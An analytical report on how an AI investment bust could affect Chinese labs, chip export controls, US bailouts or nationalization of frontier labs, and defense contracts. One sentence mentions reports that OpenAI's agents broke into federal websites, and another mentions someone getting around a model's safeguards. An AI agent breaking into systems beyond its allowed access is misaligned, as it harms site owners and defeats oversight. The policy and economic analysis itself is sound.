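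This is good evidence that Chinese labs can raise money through a stock-market crash at home. CNA's *Has China’s AI bubble burst?* (2026) also quotes analysts who thought the downturn would not necessarily harm China's AI ambitions. The evidence is weaker for a Western bust, because American AI companies were still raising record sums at the time, and investors in DeepSeek and Moonshot could still imagine a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic.

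Private valuations also take longer to fall, since nobody trades the shares every day. With the roughly 446 million shares it had in May, Zhipu would be worth about $19 billion in late November. Moonshot will soon have to ask the same Hong Kong investors to value it at more than twice that, which will test their appetite better than anything so far. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management told Reuters that the crash would "put a stop" to many companies' attempts to list.

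If investors did pull back, revenue from customers could not soon replace their money. *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the Financial Times doubts labs can keep funding more powerful models while open-weight competition pushes prices down. DeepSeek earns a gross margin of 82.9% on selling access to its models, so low prices don't necessarily mean a loss on each customer. But its total revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was 475 million yuan, and the chips for Inner Mongolia would cost more than 80 times that.

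Chatham House's claim that Chinese developers are better insulated therefore holds for only some of them. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have their own profits, and DeepSeek has enough cash to keep going for some time. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot still depend on investors, and a Western bust would probably scare those investors more than the Chinese crash did.

### How much the state could replace

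The Chinese state already takes part in many AI deals. Government-linked investors made fewer than 10 a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures that Lazarus cites. But a typical deal is small, and frontier labs now need billions of dollars at a time.

The state-backed funds set up to invest in AI are too small and too slow to replace private money quickly. The National AI Industry Investment Fund's total of 60 billion yuan is less than 40% of what DeepSeek alone raised in 2026. The fund is supposed to invest over 13 years, an average of 4.6 billion yuan a year, and to favor young companies, as Zhang describes. Another state-backed fund, announced in March 2025, will raise its money over 20 years from local governments and private firms, according to GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. The Big Fund's third phase is larger, with 344 billion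 yuan of registered capital according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025), but it is mainly meant to build up the chip industry. Kaidi Gao, a PitchBook analyst, told Lazarus that the state knows it cannot match the world's AI giants and invests where its money can be most useful, such as in chips and computing infrastructure.

State-owned companies can move faster. China Mobile invested in both Moonshot and DeepSeek within about six months, putting roughly $1.2 billion into DeepSeek's second round. It also owns a large cloud business, so it could offer computing power as well as cash. Moonshot raised $3.9 billion between January and May, so three or four investments of that size would have covered it. A handful of state companies could probably fund one or two start-ups through a bad year, but replacing private investors at all five for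 several years would be much harder.

Local governments would struggle to help. The property slump has cut what they earn from selling land, and many were deep in debt before it began. Some of the state money in Moonshot comes from cities, including mid-sized Yangzhou, which indirectly holds 1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. Cities like Yangzhou may have no more money to invest when a lab needs it, particularly if a bust has also hurt the local exporters that pay them taxes.

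State money also comes with political aims. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that such investments are meant to promote technological self-sufficiency as well as make a profit, and cited DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei chips as an example of how capital can help. Liang has estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that Huawei is two years behind. State money would keep a lab in business, but a lab that relied on it more might have to switch to Chinese chips before it wanted to, which would slow its research.

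The 2026 crash also showed that official support can misdirect private money. One small investor in Hainan told Reuters that he had bought into the rally because the government seemed to support companies like the robot maker Unitree, whose shares then halved. Leo Wang of Qianchuang Capital complained that the emphasis on technology had created a bubble in some sectors and drained money from others. Beijing had wanted household savings to help fund the AI boom, but households that have just lost money will be harder to persuade to invest.

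The state might be more selective in AI than local governments were in solar, because chips are scarce and each lab is expensive. Its recent investments have gone to a few leading start-ups. In a long bust, it would probably save DeepSeek and perhaps one or two others, and let the rest merge or close.

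## Could Chinese developers lead without a Western frontier to follow?

American labs built every model that reached the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chinese developers therefore had stronger models to learn from throughout that period. A bust that slowed the American labs would make them easier to catch, but it would also leave Chinese labs with less to copy. Whether Chinese labs took the lead would depend on how much of their progress comes from their own work and whether they could get enough chips.

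### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to reach the scores of American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was then eight months old. CAISI compared the models using item response theory, a method from school exams. It gave each model an ability θ and each test question a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the real results, which put all the models on one scale.

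DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with models that were only two months old. The two estimates differ because they use different tests. On a public set of competition math problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and online questions can end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open-weight models in general trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones.

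CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated the exercise for a newer Zhipu model and found a shorter lag. The shortest recent estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka measures the time between the day a model's weights became public and the earlier day when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score.

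| Chinese models | Estimate by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| All leading models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Moonshot Kimi K3, July 2026 | Raschka | 95 days |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |

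Kimi K3.1 Pro has two lag figures because a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had also been selling access to the model since October 23. Counting from that date, the lag at release was only 52 days.

Raschka and CAISI use different tests, so probably only part of the drop from eight months to three is real progress. The true lag may also be longer than any of these figures, because they exclude American labs' unreleased models.

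The gap between Chinese and US models can look smaller when measured in test scores than in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But once the best models score close to 100% on a test, a few points can represent months of work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore scores models only against the best of their own era.

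### What followers take from leaders

A leader pays for many experiments that fail, and a follower can skip most of them. Published papers help, but followers also benefit just from knowing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but it did not explain how it had trained them. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, 130 days later, before most American companies had one.

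tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list other things that Chinese labs get from the United States. They include smuggled chips, researchers who return home, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, and help from American models in doing the research itself. The authors think distillation deserves the most attention, because it may matter a great deal and would be relatively easy to stop.

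Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, MeriTalk reported, and the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened an inquiry covering DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In November the two committees reported that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

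Fraudulent accounts would be good evidence that the companies collected the answers, but not of how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Mahmood (2026), who testified to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, pointed out that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, since a model could learn to do this from ChatGPT conversations posted online. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. It denied copying OpenAI's reasoning but accepted that the web pages it trained on could contain text from OpenAI's models.

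Mahmood also cited a 2025 House report that judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, relies on the same report, so it and Mahmood do not independently confirm the allegation.

### What Chinese labs have invented

DeepSeek did more than copy other labs, publishing two important methods in 2024, before it released R1. Multi-head latent attention compresses the notes a model keeps on the text it has already read, so processing long documents takes much less memory. Group relative policy optimization trains a model by having it answer the same question several times and rewarding the answers that beat the group's average. It doesn't need the second large model that earlier methods usually used to estimate how good each answer was. Researchers in many countries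 now use this technique.

Chinese labs have also needed relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later and used about 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than 1% as many, yet it scored 145 on Epoch's index against Grok 4's 147. The Grok figure is very uncertain, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Distillation could also explain part of the difference. If Moonshot trained on American models' answers, it benefited from compute that American labs had paid for.

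Cybersecurity offers a partial test because American labs block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves fewer good answers for developers who train their models on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason.

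Zhipu's models do not fit that explanation. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, so Zhipu would have found it hard to copy directly, although the company might have learned from later public models with similar skills.

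Chinese labs can clearly make some progress without help, but nobody has measured how much. American efforts to stop distillation may help show this. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, the lag should grow as copying gets harder. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months in its headline, and attributes it to the crackdown, export controls and China's still-maturing chips. But by Raschka's measure, the lag at release shrank between July and November, though Moonshot might have collected its training data before the crackdown began.

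### How long catching up would take

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that people who want American labs to slow down should ask what the gap would look like afterward, and not how large it is today. They have a deliberate slowdown in mind, but the same question applies to a bust, and a simple calculation helps to answer it.

Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a follower trailing by seven months would be about 8 points behind (14 × 7/12). Now suppose a bust halves the leader's pace to 7 points a year.

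A fully independent follower would keep gaining 14 points a year. It would narrow the gap by 7 points a year and draw level after about 14 months.

A follower that only copies would repeat whatever the leader had done seven months earlier. For the first seven months after the bust, it would still be copying progress from before it, so the gap would shrink to about 4 points. After that, both would gain 7 points a year, and the follower would never catch up. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up after seven months and then stop as well.

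Real developers are somewhere in between. The table assumes that a follower makes part of its progress independently, at a steady pace, and copies the rest with a seven-month delay.

| Share of progress that is the follower's own | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 months |
| 50% | 21 months |
| 25% | 35 months |
| 0% | Never |

A shorter lag in months would not necessarily help an independent follower catch up much sooner. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026, many of them Chinese, trailed the frontier by only four months on average but still scored 8 points lower. The leading score rises in jumps, so a follower can be a few months behind and still have a large gap to close. An independent follower would need about 14 months to make up 8 points, regardless of its lag in months.

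The example assumes that the leader's pace halves, which favors the follower. For that to happen, every Western lab near the frontier would have to slow down. If even one kept its earlier pace, the gap would not close.

It also assumes that the bust does not slow the follower. If an independent follower slowed by a quarter, to 10.5 points a year, it would need 28 months to catch up instead of 14. Chinese labs might lose some funding in a bust, but a chip shortage is more likely to hold them back.

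### The shortage of chips

Huawei makes China's best-known AI chips but does not make enough of them. DeepSeek's founder estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. At that ratio, all the chips planned for DeepSeek's new data center would be equivalent to about 40,000 Nvidia chips, and the first batch Huawei could offer would be equivalent to 4,000.

In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve new subscribers, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Labs can use many of the same chips for training and for serving customers, so demand for a popular model can delay training of the next one.

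*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out that the United States has three leading frontier developers, while China has a changing group of dozens of strong ones. That makes Chinese AI hard to stop, since another lab can replace one that fails, but it also divides scarce chips among many labs.

Chinese companies can get foreign chips in three ways. One is to buy them legally, though the US has alternately tightened and loosened its export rules. In August 2025 the Trump administration licensed Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip for sale to China, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell its much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25%.

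Smuggling is another way to get chips. In *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the House Select Committee on China described legal and illegal ways China acquires AI technology. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, including in Southeast Asia. The controls mainly restrict where chips may go, but a lab can train a model on chips in another country.

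### How a bust could change the supply

Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that a bust would put pressure on US export controls on AI chips. American demand for the chips would fall, and manufacturers would lobby to sell their surplus to China. A US government facing a recession would also want better relations with the world's second-largest economy, and Beijing could ask for looser controls in return.

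Webster calls AI chips China's key bottleneck, and thinks the shortage partly explains why China has concentrated on using AI across its economy. With enough chips, Beijing might try to build the most capable systems first. He wants Congress to set a minimum level of export controls that a president could not lower alone, and to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

Trump announced the H200 sales ten days after Webster's article appeared, when there was no bust and no glut. This supports Webster's view that the controls are fragile. It also means that the controls can loosen without a bust, so a bust would cause only part of any later loosening.

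Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral student writing in the Indian magazine The Week, expects the opposite. Mahajan thinks a bust would leave the hardware industry with fewer, larger and more cautious companies, which could make advanced chips harder for China to get. But the industry is already very concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. A chipmaker that lost its largest American customers would also have more reason to sell to Chinese ones. Webster's prediction seems more likely for the first year or two. After that, Mahajan could be right about supply, but because chipmakers that stopped building factories during the bust would have fewer chips to sell to anyone.

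Surplus chips could reach Chinese labs even if export controls stayed the same. Data center operators with idle chips would cut their rents, including some in countries where Chinese companies can rent. Bankrupt owners might sell used chips to anyone who would pay, which would make smuggling easier. The United States could restrict remote access or check more carefully where chips end up, but a government worried about the economy might not want to hurt data center operators further.

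In a glut, surviving American labs would get cheap chips too, without needing a license, and could train larger models for the same money. Access would matter more to Chinese labs than price. Chip supply already limits DeepSeek more than money does, so it would gain far more from permission to buy Nvidia's best chips than from a discount on chips it can already buy.

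## Would governments rescue or take over failing labs?

If private investors stopped funding American AI labs, the US government could fund them instead. In 2008 and 2009, it rescued the insurer AIG, the carmaker General Motors and hundreds of banks. A rescued OpenAI or Anthropic would be a state-backed developer, so frontier development could shift that way without moving to China. A rescue would depend on what the law allows and which part of the industry politicians would want to save.

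### From loans to full ownership

The table runs from the mildest form of help to the strongest.

| Form | Who decides | What the law requires | Control it brings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or guarantee | An agency with lending powers, or the Federal Reserve in a crisis | A lending law that covers the borrower | Whatever conditions the lender sets | AIG, 2008 |
| Minority stake | An agency and the company | Money that Congress has already approved, unless the shares are a gift | Often very little | Intel, 2025 |
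| Conservatorship | A regulator | A special law for the industry | All the powers of management | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Majority or full ownership | Congress, or a president with money to spend | The owners' consent, a bankruptcy, or a law plus fair payment | Choice of directors and strategy | General Motors, 2009 |

AIG had insured banks around the world against losses on mortgage debt, and in September 2008 it ran out of cash to pay them. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, using a power to lend to almost any company in an emergency. In return, the government received 79.9% of AIG and insisted on a new chief executive. So a loan can bring as much control as a purchase if the borrower is desperate. Total support later reached about $182 billion, and the government had made a profit of almost $23 billion by the time it sold its last shares in 2012.

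The Fed could not do the same for OpenAI or any other single failing lab, because in 2010 Congress limited its emergency lending to programs that are open to many borrowers and approved by the Treasury secretary. A program for data center debt in general might qualify, as the Fed's 2020 program to buy many companies' bonds did.

After the Senate blocked a rescue of the carmakers in December 2008, President Bush lent General Motors $13.4 billion from the $700 billion that Congress had approved for financial institutions. The Obama administration then forced out GM's chief executive and put the company through bankruptcy. The Treasury ended up owning 60.8% of a new GM that had shed most of its debts. It chose most of the directors but left decisions about the cars to the managers. The Treasury spent about $50 billion on the rescue and lost about $11 billion of it. OpenAI expects to burn almost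 $50 billion in 2026 alone, and the crisis fund that paid for GM's rescue closed to new spending in 2010.

A president can fund a stake in a company without a new law by using money Congress has already approved. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in grants for Intel's chip factories into shares. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Malay Mail (2026), and Trump said he should have asked for more.

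In May 2026 the Commerce Department used the Intel model again on a smaller scale, agreeing to give nine quantum-computing companies a total of $2 billion in grants in return for shares (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). That sum would keep OpenAI going for about 16 days, so rescuing a lab this way would require much more approved funding.

Conservatorship puts a regulator in charge of a company without making the government its owner. In September 2008, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, took over the powers of their directors and shareholders under a law Congress had passed five weeks earlier. No such law covers AI labs. A lab that ran out of money would go through ordinary bankruptcy court, where the lender that funds a company's continued operation has a great deal of influence. The government could be that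 lender, as it was for GM.

The government would need a law to take over a lab whose owners refused. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires fair payment to the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic would together cost $2.75 trillion at their latest valuations, or $550 billion if those valuations fell by 80%. A takeover would therefore cost least when a lab is already failing, and in a bankruptcy like GM's, the old shareholders might get nothing.

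### What Washington has said

The US debate began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could help finance data centers. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quotes her original idea of a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" and her later, vaguer version, in which the private sector and government would each play their part. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI had also sent the government a paper asking for manufacturing incentives to cover data centers, so it was still seeking another form of federal help. Officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration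 Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that Washington would have to bail it out.

In June 2026 discussion shifted from guarantees to government or public ownership of shares. Trump said of the AI companies that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become their partner. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50% of the leading labs. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and had proposed that other labs do the same, according to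 BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Fortune (2026) called a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That fits a stake the government pays for, but OpenAI reportedly offered the shares for free. At the latest valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion. If the government bought new shares at that price, the money would cover about 17 months of OpenAI's spending at the 2026 rate, while a gift of shares would bring OpenAI no money. A gift could still make a later rescue more likely, because the government would own shares that could lose their value. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) similarly argues that a government that owns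 shares in AI companies has a financial reason to help them grow.

Trump told TIME in late September that he would not nationalize the labs, but when the interviewers asked about taking shares, as with Intel, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded less willing to help. In September he said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for the labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October, as technology shares fell worldwide, he dismissed the idea that AI posed a "systemic" risk to the economy (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). But analysts in his own department had warned in a leaked paper of "significant risk" to the economic system from AI firms (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report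 warning of its dire risks*, relaying reporting by NOTUS).

Opponents of a bailout want politicians to rule one out before a crash. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges lawmakers to prepare now to resist the industry's demands. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors the executive branch, wants Democrats to reject public money for AI firms under any circumstances, partly for electoral reasons. In its *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that rescuing bankers in 2008 and 2009 crippled the Obama administration, and that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to bail out AI firms.

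The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the bailout has already started. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits, government purchases, help with exports and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, say much the same about a bill before Congress in November. But AI Now defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and most items on its list are subsidies to an industry that was still raising record sums. These subsidies make data centers cheaper to build, but they would not pay OpenAI's bills if its investors left.

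### Whom a rescue would save

The US government saved AIG mainly to protect the banks that AIG owed money to. It did not save Lucent, whose shareholders lost far more than its lenders did. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that labs are not like banks and that no technology company is too big to fail. This is mostly right for customers, since a company that loses access to ChatGPT can buy a similar service from Google.

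The case for rescuing investors is harder to dismiss because the sums are so large. The economist Dean Baker, who opposes bailouts, estimates that AI-related companies are worth well over $25 trillion. In *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026), he calculates that a return to historic price levels would wipe about $40 trillion off the whole stock market. A loss like that could cause a deep recession. But the US stock market also fell by half after the dot-com boom, and the US government let the internet companies fail. Governments usually feel forced to intervene when the losses are on debt, because lenders who lose money stop lending to everyone else.

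The companies that own data centers and chips owe most AI debt. One example is the vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. A government could protect lenders by guaranteeing those debts or renting the empty buildings, without paying for any training runs. Guaranteeing the labs' compute contracts would be a much bigger commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic have each planned or committed to spend more than $850 billion, so guaranteeing both in full would cost over twice the $700 billion that Congress approved for the bank bailout in 2008. A bankruptcy court could let a lab drop most of those contracts, as GM dropped many of its dealers.

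Even a large bailout might not stop frontier research from shrinking. To prevent that, the government would have to pay for training every year, and the obvious reason to do so would be fear of losing to China. That reason is weaker while Google can pay for its own training, because the United States would keep a leading lab at no public cost. If Google cut back too, the government would be much more likely to rescue at least one lab.

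### Control without ownership

A government can also gradually gain control over private AI developers without formally owning them, which is called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects this to happen in stages. The government would first require information, such as test results and reports of large training runs. It would then begin deciding who may use which models, and later bring the labs into its own work through classified projects and first claim on chips and power. A formal takeover would follow only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The essay's possible triggers include a model with alarming abilities in hacking or biology, a training run that officials learn about too late, and a Chinese breakthrough.

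In June 2026 the US government became more involved in how labs release their models. An executive order created a voluntary arrangement for labs to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order rejected any licensing system. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for all users. OpenAI then delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, BNN Bloomberg reports. Anthropic's models became available again on July 1.

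The Cairo Review says officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the tip reportedly came from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic thought the flaw was too limited to justify the restrictions. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but its stake apparently did not stop it from reporting the flaw.

The government owned no shares in Anthropic, yet it took the company's best products off the market for almost three weeks. It did own almost 10% of Intel, but had promised to vote those shares as the directors wished. This is strong evidence that control does not depend on ownership. The Anthropic case is also a reason to expect less formal nationalization, since officials who can already delay a model have less need to buy its developer.

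However, this kind of control brings a lab no money and could drive investors away. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who worked at such a lab for several years, describes a hypothetical downward spiral that starts with a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon in early 2026. Investors worry that the government might seize the lab's work, so the lab's valuation drops and it can no longer pay for the compute it has ordered. The government provides guarantees, demands board seats and classified projects in return, and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

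Events since then do not support the first part of that story. Anthropic raised $107 billion in new capital in November, five months after the withdrawal. Investors may have decided that the risk was small next to the company's growth, though they might give it more weight in a bust. The Cairo Review suggests that each American intervention also makes open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to foreign customers, since Washington cannot switch off a model that a customer runs on its own machines. Soft nationalization could therefore help Chinese developers gain market share even if no American lab ran out of money.

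The Chinese government has similar reasons to avoid seizing labs outright. It already steers them through model registration, state customers and the allocation of computing power, and according to the essay, a takeover might drive away the researchers who make the labs valuable.

### Would a public lab be safer?

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over both labs and split each in two. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and regional utilities would run the data centers. Executives and investors would get no payout, and salaries would follow civil-service scales. The public labs would stop competing to train ever larger models and would focus on being useful rather than on pursuing artificial general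 intelligence.

They wrote in August, when technology shares were falling, and assumed that leading models had become near-identical commodities. Anthropic's share sale three months later weakens their forecast but doesn't settle what should happen to a lab that does fail. Spencer Ackerman would nationalize the labs without waiting for a failure. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that private owners should not hold it. Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes demands for public control as a feature of every major technological revolution.

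Public ownership would remove the pressure to please investors only if the government owned the whole lab and did not need it to make money. Even then, a public lab that existed to stay ahead of China would be under pressure to hurry. NASA has no shareholders, but its managers had a launch schedule to keep. In 1986 they launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers at the company that built its boosters had warned against flying in such cold weather, and seven people died.

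Congress could question a public lab's managers and cut their budget, which it cannot do to OpenAI. But governments often supervise their own projects badly. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because its job of promoting nuclear power conflicted with its job of regulating it. Secrecy would make supervision worse. Securities law required Anthropic to publish its warning about AI speeding up its own progress, but a classified lab would publish no prospectus, and outside researchers would find it harder to test its models.

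Security is the best argument for public ownership. Intelligence agencies have more experience than any start-up at keeping secrets from foreign spies, and the theft of a model's weights could undo many of a lab's precautions. But the government's security record is mixed. In 2015 it admitted that hackers had stolen background records on more than 21 million people. TIME's interviewers also asked Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into federal websites.

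A lot would also depend on who was president. Trump repeated in the same interview that he opposed regulating AI because it could put companies out of business, so a lab under his control might be no more careful than a private one. The next president could reverse the lab's priorities, for better or worse. A military that paid for the lab would probably want fewer limits on how it used the models, and nobody outside the government could easily refuse that demand.

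Staff might leave if the government took over a lab. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as people intend, to go first, because they hold strong views and can afford to give up their shares. A takeover meant to improve safety would then begin by losing the people who work on it. Others would leave over pay, since civil-service salaries stop just short of $200,000 while the best AI researchers earn millions. High pay at a rescued lab could also provoke a political backlash. When AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses in 2009, the House of Representatives voted to tax such payments at 90%. Congress could avoid the civil-service pay scales by using private contractors, which run almost all of America's national laboratories and set their own salaries, but Schneier and Sanders reject such generous pay.

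A public lab of this kind would probably be safer than OpenAI is now, mainly because it would do less frontier work. But Google and the Chinese labs would not have to slow down with it. A government that had rescued a lab to beat those competitors would be unlikely to accept less frontier work, and its lab could face the same competitive pressure with less outside scrutiny.

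## Could defense and intelligence contracts replace private money?

A lab that lost its investors could try to sell more to the US military and intelligence agencies, which would bring in public money without a government rescue. The known contracts are far too small to replace private investment. At its 2026 rate, OpenAI would spend the combined maximum value of the Pentagon's four 2025 awards to frontier labs in under a week. But the Pentagon has more power over labs than the size of these awards suggests, as its 2026 dispute with Anthropic showed.

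### What the contracts are worth

Each 2025 award has a ceiling, the most the government can pay. The government commits money in stages and may never spend the full amount. When OpenAI won its award, the Pentagon committed about 1% of the ceiling.

| Date | Lab | Agreement | Ceiling | Money known to be committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Prototype AI tools for the Pentagon | $200 million | About $2 million at signing |
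| July 2025 | Anthropic | Two years of work for the Pentagon's AI office | $200 million | Unclear |
| July 2025 | Google and xAI | Work for the same office | $200 million each | Unclear |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Models for classified Pentagon systems | None announced | Unclear |

Some government work earns a lab almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. In April 2026, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. Anthropic also gave national security agencies free help securing critical software, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

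A $200 million contract ceiling equals 2% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, but the contract lasts a year or more rather than three months. If the Pentagon paid Anthropic's full award evenly over two years, Anthropic would receive $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of its third-quarter revenue.

Commercial sales can grow by much more than that in a single quarter. OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, going by the losses and margins that 金融界 reports. Even its advertising business, which started in February, was on track by August to earn $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), more than all four 2025 awards could pay in total.

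The next table shows how many $200 million contracts, each paid in full within a year, would cover some of the labs' main costs.

| Cost | Amount | Contracts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 | About $0.7 billion | 3 or 4 |
| A year of Anthropic's computing for research and future models, at the rate of early 2026 | $19.4 billion | 97 |
| OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | 225 |

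The training-run figure is a rough estimate. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would take about 350 million hours to do Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, costing $700 million at $2 an hour. So the Pentagon could fairly easily pay for a run on the scale of 2025's largest. But a lab also has to pay for the experiments before the final run, and newer models probably cost more to train.

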